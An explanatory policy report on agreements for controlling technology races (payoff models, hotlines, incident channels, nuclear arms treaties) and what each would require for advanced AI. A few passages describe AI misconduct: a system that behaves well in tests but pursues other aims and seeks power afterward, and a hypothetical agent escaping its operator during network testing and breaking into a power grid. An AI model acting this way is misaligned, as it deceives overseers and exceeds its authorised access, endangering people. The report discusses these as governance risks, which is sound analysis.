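# International agreements for controlling races in dangerous technologies, and what each would require for advanced AI

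## What an agreement to slow a technology race must do

International agreements on dangerous technologies commit states, and through them firms, to limits on what they build, test, own or sell. Many of these agreements respond to a race, in which each side speeds up or accepts more danger because it fears a rival will get there first. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear missiles and later signed treaties that capped them. Other agreements forbid chemical weapons, restrict the spread of nuclear weapons, or only set up direct communication between rival capitals. Most of the technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and dangerous uses, which often rely on the same equipment. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs.

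Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now a candidate for such an agreement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that heads of rival firms voiced support and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the firms already in front. The obstacle, as in earlier races, is that a firm or state willing to slow down with its rivals may not dare to do so alone.

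### A race in numbers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. Both want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important work. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that skimps on precautions. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the shared danger. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half.

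Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. If both countries restrain themselves, each can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. If one accelerates alone, it can expect ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8 and its rival can expect 4, but the danger reduces both payoffs by the same amount. The table gives the results for a small danger and a larger one, with the first country's payoff before the second's.

| Choices | Danger costs 1 | Danger costs 3 |
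|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| First restrains, second accelerates | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| First accelerates, second restrains | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When the danger reduces payoffs by 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, since 7 beats 6 and 5 beats 3. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, though joint restraint would have given them 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the danger reduces payoffs by 3, each country does best to match its rival, since restraint yields 6 rather than 5 if the rival restrains itself, and accelerating yields 3 rather than 1 if the rival accelerates. Joint restraint and joint racing are then both stable, and game theorists call this a coordination game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The game changes from the first kind to the second where c, the loss from the danger, equals (½ − x)(A − B),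 the value of the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating, which is 2 here.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar ordering in a richer model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. When the risk is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and when it is high, only restraint is stable.

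An agreement is not worth having if the risk of disaster from racing is low enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both developed unsafely earned 2 each per round, against 1 each for two safe players, so without a risk of disaster they were jointly better off racing. Two safe players did better over the whole game only when the risk that unsafe players built up could exceed about 13%. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

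Analysts disagree about which game describes advanced AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a trust dilemma, because states value survival above all and such a race endangers it. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how high the risk must be for stopping to be the better choice. Let W be the value of victory, D the harm from catastrophe, and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If the rival has stopped, building has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD and stopping has a value of zero, so stopping is better once q exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10%. Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly put the danger at 10% or more, though a treaty would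 depend on what governments believe.

The post correctly points out that this threshold contains no term for losing to the rival, so the fear of defeat cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does increase the trust that restraint requires. With the danger at 3 in the table, a country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If the payoff for being left behind were −10 instead of 1, it would have to be about 93% sure, and few governments have ever been that sure of a rival on its word alone.

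### From the table to the terms of a treaty

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argued that two sides are more likely to cooperate when each would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting the other, when both do well under joint restraint and badly under joint hostility, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Negotiators can influence several of these conditions, but they first have to define restraint.

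An agreement's definitions can fail in unexpected places. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate several types of missile, including the Soviet SS-23. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) recounts that in 1990 East Germany announced it was scrapping SS-23s of its own, and the United States learned for the first time that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them. None of the three had joined the treaty, so it was debatable whether the Soviet Union had broken it.

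An agreement must also reveal cheating while there is still time to act. Verification, the process of gathering evidence that another party is keeping its obligations, usually starts with *declarations*, which are formal statements of what a party holds and where. Under New START, the 2011 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged such data about their forces. *Inspections* test declarations on site. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends people into nuclear plants to check that states are not making weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may also demand a *challenge inspection*, in which inspectors go at short notice to a site that another party names as suspect.

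*National technical means* are a state's own instruments for watching from outside, such as a satellite that photographs missile silos. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* also counts sensors in the air, on land and at sea. Parties to treaties that rely on these instruments promise not to interfere with them or hide things from them. The parties may still block ordinary spying, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that a sensor loses the treaty's protection if one party does not recognise it as legitimate.

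This monitoring is meant to detect *breakout*, a secret or open move from compliance to the forbidden capability. A state might expel the inspectors from its civil enrichment plant and start making bomb-grade uranium. The *response window* is the time other states have, once they notice, to act before the move becomes decisive. If the plant needs twelve months to produce enough for a bomb and other states notice after two, they have ten. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, a longer delay in detection lets a cheat build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the forum post quotes, argued in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because a state only months behind might stay behind for good.

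No agreement is perfectly verifiable. The same 2009 issue of The Foreign Service Journal proposes a practical three-question test. Can the watchers' ability to detect violations exceed the violators' ability to hide them? Is the verification good enough given the other parties' record and the harm a violation would do? Are there remedies that could reverse the damage in time? The answer to the third question depends on the parties' power as much as on their sensors. More intrusive checks would make violations easier to detect, but they can also expose a party's secrets to its rival.

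Prompt discovery of cheating reduces the need for penalties, because the victim can speed up too. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, if it does, the cheat gets 5 instead of 7. If the chance of timely discovery is d, the expected payoff from cheating is 7 − 2d, which is less than the 6 from honest restraint when d exceeds one half. If d is lower than that, the agreement also needs penalties. At d = ¼, a cheat that is caught must lose more than 2 further points.

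Somebody has to impose those penalties. The IAEA, for instance, can only report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, which may order sanctions or force. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, judged enforcement both harder and more important than verification for a world without nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that no realistic commitment between states could change how they rank the possible outcomes when survival is at stake. If they are right, penalties can sustain an ordinary arms treaty, but restraint on superintelligence depends on each party believing that the technology itself would be ruinous.

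The rivals in the table are also equally matched, which real rivals seldom are. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both sides move at the same pace, and the laggard can raise its own chance from 20% to 50% by accelerating alone. With the same prizes, the laggard gains 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points by cheating, which is more than the 2 points it loses to the danger. The leader can raise its chance only from 80% to 90%, so it gains 0.8 points and has no reason to cheat. If the winner must give 2 of its 10 points to the loser, the laggard's gain from cheating falls to 1.2 points, less than it loses to the danger, and both sides do better than in an open race. The weakness of this bargain is that the winner must hand over the points when it has the least need to keep its word.

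*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same asymmetry in a model where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states are most tempted to sprint when they are nearly level. When the gap is wider, the leader prefers to pause under some conditions, while the laggard races on because it sees a small chance to overtake. Existing agreements offer something to both leaders and laggards. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA and its chemical counterpart help members with peaceful uses of the technology, which appeals to states that have less of it. States with advanced nuclear industries hold 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board.

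### What there is to limit in AI

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and a *training run* is the process that sets them. Software repeatedly gives the model text, images or practice tasks, scores its output, and adjusts the numbers slightly. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. A single processor would need lifetimes to train a leading model, so developers divide the arithmetic among many thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange results. The chips therefore sit close together in data centres, with fast connections and large supplies of power and cooling. *Compute* is the usual word for the chips' processing power.

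A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic calculation, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. An Nvidia H100, a chip often used as a unit of computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Treaty designers are drawn to limiting compute because chips are physical goods with few makers, while algorithms are easy to copy and move. However, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, which would let a developer reach a forbidden capability while staying under a fixed FLOP limit, so the limit would have to be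 lowered over time.

In late 2026 the United States and China lead in AI. The strongest publicly available models come from the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status could lead to war between the United States and China.

### Two fears, and a race that some deny

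*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the fears behind proposals for an AI agreement. One is that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, for instance by finding and destroying their nuclear submarines or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures to work even against superintelligence. But even if he is right, a state that fears being dominated may strike early in a crisis and start a war.

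The other fear is that humans will lose control of the AI. Training rewards a system's behaviour, whatever the reasons behind it, so a system that behaves well in tests may pursue different aims afterwards, and power and resources help with almost any aim. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In the table, the fear of a rival widens the gap between A and B, which favours racing, while the fear of losing control raises c, which favours restraint. Much of the disagreement over AI agreements is about which effect is larger.

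Some analysts deny that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a China locked in such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Perry World House expects the contest to intensify. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute points to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

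Company roadmaps are weak evidence of government policy, and a government that says nothing in public may still have a policy. The sceptics argue more convincingly that Beijing has not yet committed itself to racing than that it will not. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep telling it that a race is on.

A narrower objection concerns the word "arms". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, since AI has uses across the whole economy. Many prefer "technology race". The distinction matters for a treaty because limiting AI, unlike giving up a weapon, may also mean giving up medicines and economic growth.

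### Kinds of agreement

Published surveys sort the options by what an international body would do. Ho and colleagues describe four: a commission that builds expert consensus, an organisation that sets safety standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that spreads access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and distinguished seven models:

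- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

These groupings help with designing an institution, but they reveal little about how much a party gives up by joining, which the reasoning in the payoff table depends on. The agreements can be ranked roughly by that measure, starting with hotlines and incident channels, which oblige rivals only to talk. Equal limits cap what two rivals hold but leave each with an arsenal. Under non-proliferation, states without a weapon forgo it and admit inspectors, and under a complete ban everyone gives it up. Rules for competing firms reach further into each party's economy, because governments must police their own companies. Peace settlements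 can require a state to hand back territory or share control of its heavy industry. International ownership requires parties to give up the most, because it removes the dangerous technology from national control altogether.

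## Hotlines and incident channels: the United States, the Soviet Union and China

In communication agreements, states promise to warn each other, and sometimes to keep their forces from doing things that look like the start of an attack, without giving up any weapons or research programmes. These agreements are meant to stop a state from going to war, or speeding up its own programme, because it has misread an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several, the best known in 1963, 1972 and 1987. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

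### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Moscow sent a second letter with harsher terms before President Kennedy had answered the first. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that created a direct link for emergencies. Each had to keep its end working and deliver any message promptly to its head of government.

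The first US-Soviet hotline was a pair of teleprinters rather than the red telephone shown in films. Writing gave leaders time to think, and each side used its own language, which reduced the risk of a hasty translation. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

The leaders first made serious use of the link during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the US aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop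 its advance, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria.

Nobody can measure how many wars hotlines have prevented. The memorandum also doesn't require either government to send a message. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed parts of the Soviet military, though historians disagree about how seriously. The hotline was working, but neither leader used it, and Washington learned of the alarm only later.

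### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships routinely shadowed and harassed each other. The US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies reached an agreement in May 1972.

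The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement requires ships to keep well clear of each other and signal their manoeuvres. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each party must normally give three to five days' warning of exercises that could endanger shipping or aircraft. The agreement sets no minimum distance and does not cover submerged submarines. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and officers from both navies meet every year to review incidents. The only penalty for a breach is having to explain it at that meeting.

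This agreement has the best evidence of success. According to US Navy figures discussed in a 1985 study by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The Soviet navy was growing and sailing more widely over that period, so incidents per encounter probably fell more steeply. But relations also warmed in the early 1970s, and the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the agreement. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped, which counts in the agreement's favour.

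The rules worked when neither navy wanted a collision. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters where Moscow said they had no right to sail. The agreement covered only the high seas, and it could do little to prevent a deliberate collision anywhere.

### The 1987 Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The hotline connects leaders in a crisis, but most messages rivals need to exchange are routine. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Staff there exchange messages in fixed formats day and night. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the planned date, the launch area and the warhead's expected landing area.

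There is less evidence that the centres prevented incidents, because the available figures only count messages. Under New START alone, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. When Russia suspended the treaty that year, it stopped sending these notifications but said it would still give notice of missile launches under a separate, more modest agreement.

A government can receive a warning and still fail to pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile attack, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

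### What the United States and China put in writing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where US officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the outcomes.

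The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains two commitments on AI. The countries will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November 2026, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

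The White House listed the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese list refers only to AI. The difference may only be branding, but it could matter if one side later called a malfunctioning military drone an AI incident and the other replied that no superintelligence was involved. Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

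Neither commitment restricts what either country may build. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She notes that they include no verification or enforcement. The Chinese summary of the September meeting also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The two governments had made a narrower and clearer statement in 2024, when they agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

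### What officials said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. Agreeing to guardrails was a change of tone for Trump. In September he had said he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

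The most specific claim came from Bessent, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule is broader, since it would require human involvement even when an automatic defence shoots down an incoming missile. The second would apply only to the decision to launch a major operation.

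AsiaOne's report of the agreement relies on that interview and cites no written text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the understanding amounts to one side's account of a conversation. A later American government could disown it, and a Chinese government could say it never agreed to those words.

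It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since it was formally created. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that a first AI dialogue took place within the September trade talks, before the summit that formally created the dialogue. Asked on 8 October when the new body would first meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman gave no date and referred the question to "the competent department", the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the November exchange was still due. AsiaOne's account of the summit describes the leaders' own discussion but no separate session of officials, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

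### What a working AI channel would need

Suppose a Chinese company tells an AI agent to test the company's network defences. The agent escapes and enters the control systems of a power company in Texas. The American defenders see an intrusion from China and cannot tell whether it is an accident or the start of an attack. A useful alert would give them the addresses the agent is using, when it escaped and how to shut it out.

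The parties would first have to define a reportable incident. One model is an American-Soviet agreement of 1971, which requires immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. An AI version could likewise combine a cause, such as a system acting outside its operator's control, with a consequence, such as entry into critical networks in the other country. A definition based on the cause alone would cover thousands of trivial software faults, while requiring proof of serious harm would delay alerts until they were too late to help.

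The channel also needs a named office at each end that is always staffed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. So far a finance minister and a trade negotiator have led the AI talks, while the two militaries negotiate their own memorandum. An alert about a military system might therefore reach an economic ministry first. The Norwegian rocket caused a false alarm after the advance warning stopped at the wrong office.

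A channel also works only if the other side answers. In August 2022 China suspended several military contacts to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If a channel closes when relations worsen, it is unavailable when it is most useful. The parties could commit to acknowledging every alert, whatever the state of relations, and test the line regularly, as the hotline's operators did.

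Reporting deadlines are harder to set for AI accidents than for missile tests, which are scheduled in advance. A workable rule might require a brief alert within an hour or two of discovery and a fuller report some days later. In most cases a company would discover the problem before its government did, so each country would also need a domestic rule requiring companies to report even faster. After the summit, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) noted that OpenAI had called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats. Voluntary reporting would leave gaps, since a company that has lost control of its product has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

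The greatest obstacle is that reporting an incident gives away information. In the Texas example, the alert would reveal something about how the agent escaped and what the model can do. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a good reason not to be candid.

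In a simple model, a government reports an incident when p × H is greater than L. Here p is the chance that the rival will notice the incident and take it for an attack, H is the harm if it does, and L is the harm from disclosing what the report contains. If H is 100 and p is 5%, the government will report only if L is less than 5. When an agent breaks into a foreign power grid, p is high and the government has good reason to report it. If a model escapes control inside a laboratory and goes no further, p is close to zero and the government probably won't report it, although its rival would badly want to know.

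The parties could reduce L by agreeing that an alert is not an admission of fault, that neither will publish it, and that neither will impose sanctions based on an alert alone. The two navies handled complaints similarly, in closed meetings between professionals. But no state can check what a rival's intelligence service does with a report, so the more dependable protection is a short, fixed form containing only what the recipient needs to respond.

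### Do channels replace limits or prepare for them?

One objection to incident channels is that they let governments appear to act while the race goes on. They can also make racing more attractive by making it safer. In the previous section's game, mutual restraint was stable when the shared danger from racing took 3 points from each side. If a hotline reduced that loss to 1 point, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and both sides would race. This effect is probably small for AI, because much of the danger comes from losing control of the technology, which a communication channel does little to prevent.

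Defenders reply that channels build the habits and offices that limits later need. The dates seem to support them.

| Channel | Signed | Limit that followed | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | Partial ban on nuclear tests | August 1963 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May 1972 | First strategic arms limits | 26 May 1972 |
| Risk Reduction Centers | September 1987 | Ban on intermediate-range missiles | December 1987 |

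But in all three cases the talks on limits had begun before the channel existed: in 1958 for nuclear tests, in 1969 for strategic arms and in 1981 for intermediate-range missiles. The channels therefore did not lead to the talks, and fear of war and improving relations probably produced both. A channel did not slow the competition by itself either. Between the hotline and the first strategic limits, the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grew from about 100 to about 1,500.

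The Risk Reduction Centers are the best evidence that a channel can help prepare for later agreements, because they soon carried the data that the missile treaties required. An AI channel could do something similar if its staff learned to exchange technical reports that both sides trusted. Bessent expected the two sides to share test practices in their dialogue, which would be a start, because a limit on dangerous capabilities needs an agreed way to measure them.

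The history also has no example of a channel producing limits without a parallel negotiation, and the 2026 outcomes include no negotiation on limiting AI. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

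## Equal limits on two rivals: the strategic arms treaties

Unlike a hotline, an equal-limits treaty restricts how many weapons two rivals can have. It sets the same ceiling for each, and both keep an arsenal large enough to deter the other. The United States signed a series of these treaties with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. The most detailed were the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 and New START of 2010. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

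### What the treaties counted

Warheads are small and easy to hide, so negotiators mostly counted the missiles, launchers and bombers that carry them. The INF Treaty had the simplest ceiling, zero. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so even one after the deadline would be a violation. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Chris McGuire, a former US arms control official, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026).

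START I capped long-range missiles and bombers at 1,600 and their warheads at 6,000, but the two sides did not count actual warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that each side counted the other's launchers, assumed each held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads attributed to that type of missile. For most new types, the treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor sets this number at the most warheads the type had carried in a flight test.

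Attribution under START I was easy to check, but it counted warheads that did not exist. The United States removed the ballistic missiles from four submarines and left the launch tubes in place. The treaty still counted each submarine as carrying 24 missiles with 8 warheads each, for a total of 4 × 24 × 8 = 768 warheads.

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile.

| | START I | New START |
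|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 deployed |
| Launchers and bombers, including those not deployed | No overall limit | 800 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 deployed |
| Count for one missile | Number attributed to its type | Number on board |
| Count for one bomber | 1, or 8 to 10 with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 1 |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Monitors at factory gates | Yes | No |

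The negotiators compromised by counting each bomber as one warhead, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers and inspectors would have found none. A bomber can carry 16 or more, so the true arsenals were larger than 1,550. New START also set no limit on stored warheads or spare missiles. Its ceiling of 800 was meant to restrict how many spare missiles a party could quickly put into launchers.

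### One missile, from factory to scrapyard

Under New START, Russia had to notify the United States at least 48 hours before a new mobile missile left its assembly plant in Votkinsk. Each missile had a *unique identifier*, usually its factory serial number, recorded in a database that both countries shared. A missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between declared sites, and if the Americans found it anywhere else, Russia would be in violation.

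When the missile reached its base, Russia updated the database, and every six months the two countries exchanged totals. Each could check the other's figures with up to 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with working weapons and up to eight at places such as storage depots and test ranges.

American inspectors arrived at a Russian base at short notice, and their hosts listed the number of warheads on every missile there. The inspectors checked serial numbers and chose one missile. The Russians opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design, and the Americans counted the covered shapes. If they counted five where the list gave four, the declaration was false. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) recounts that the negotiators regulated even the flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape" that inspectors could bring.

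Repeated random inspections can expose large-scale cheating, though checking a single missile proves little. Suppose Russia had 300 deployed missiles and put undeclared warheads on 30 of them. If inspectors checked ten missiles at random each year, they would have a 65% chance each year of finding at least one of the 30. If Russia cheated on only five missiles, the chance would be about 15%. The US government accepted the risk of missing small-scale cheating. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates concluded that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating", and officials argued that the United States could respond to any attempt by adding warheads of its own.

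When Russia retired the missile, it had to destroy it by an agreed procedure, and American inspectors could visit to confirm this. Workers also had to cut the lifting mechanism off the launch vehicle. If Russia wanted to keep the vehicle for other work, it had to repaint it so that it looked different from a working launcher in satellite images. START I had been stricter, also requiring workers to saw the launcher's frame in half and cut 0.78 metres off the chassis.

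### Why monitors left the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled both, so the United States stationed inspectors outside it around the clock, and the Soviet Union did the same at a missile plant in Utah. Every vehicle large enough to carry a missile had to leave the fenced Votkinsk plant through a single gate, where inspectors weighed and measured it. START I kept this system for mobile missiles, which are hard to count once they have dispersed.

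New START dropped the gate monitors for three reasons. Russia disliked restrictions on mobile missiles because, in practice, they affected only its own forces. Production had fallen from dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s to fewer than ten, and one American inspector recalled going months without a missile to inspect. Most importantly, 15 years of monitoring under START I had given the United States a reliable count of Russia's mobile missiles.

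Critics objected that the Americans would gradually lose track of new missiles. New START partly compensated by requiring serial numbers for all long-range missiles and bombers, where START I had required them only for mobile missiles. New START could use a lighter system because START I had already produced a trusted count.

### How the parties handled disputes

Each treaty had a commission in which officials from both countries met privately and decided by consensus. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission normally met twice a year. It could revise technical rules without a new vote in the US Senate, but it could not change the ceilings.

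The commission helped solve practical problems. In 2012, for example, it agreed on equipment to detect tampering during inspections. It also offered a way to deal with loopholes. New START defined a mobile launcher as self-propelled, and critics feared that Russia could escape the definition by putting missiles on railway cars, which are not self-propelled. Supporters replied that a broader definition in the treaty covered any launcher and that the commission could settle the details.

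It was less successful when one party thought the other was gaining an advantage. Russia complained for years that the United States could reverse the changes that removed submarine launch tubes and bombers from the count. The treaty let Russia see a demonstration of the method but not reject it, and the dispute was still open when the two countries extended the treaty in 2021.

The INF Treaty's commission failed to resolve a more serious accusation. In 2014 the United States said that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, beyond the permitted range. Russia denied it and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The right to inspect had ended in 2001, and inspectors could not have told the missile's range from its casing anyway. When Russia displayed the missile's canister in January 2019, American officials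 stayed away because a stationary exhibit could not show the missile's range. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August and 16 days later tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. American officials had also complained that China, which never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles.

### New START's suspension and expiry

New START worked as intended for nine years. Both countries used their full quota of inspections every year, including after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and they carried out 328 in all. Between 2011 and 2017 the United States cut its deployed warheads from 1,800 to 1,393. Russia's count was already below the limit in 2011, rose to 1,796 in 2016, and fell to 1,444 by the deadline in February 2018. Critics took the 2011 count as proof that the treaty was unnecessary. Russia was retiring old missiles anyway, but the timing of the later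 cuts suggests that the limit mattered.

In March 2020 the two countries paused inspections because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed them. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia formally halted inspections in August 2022, and the United States first found Russia in breach in January 2023. President Putin suspended Russia's participation a month later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas.

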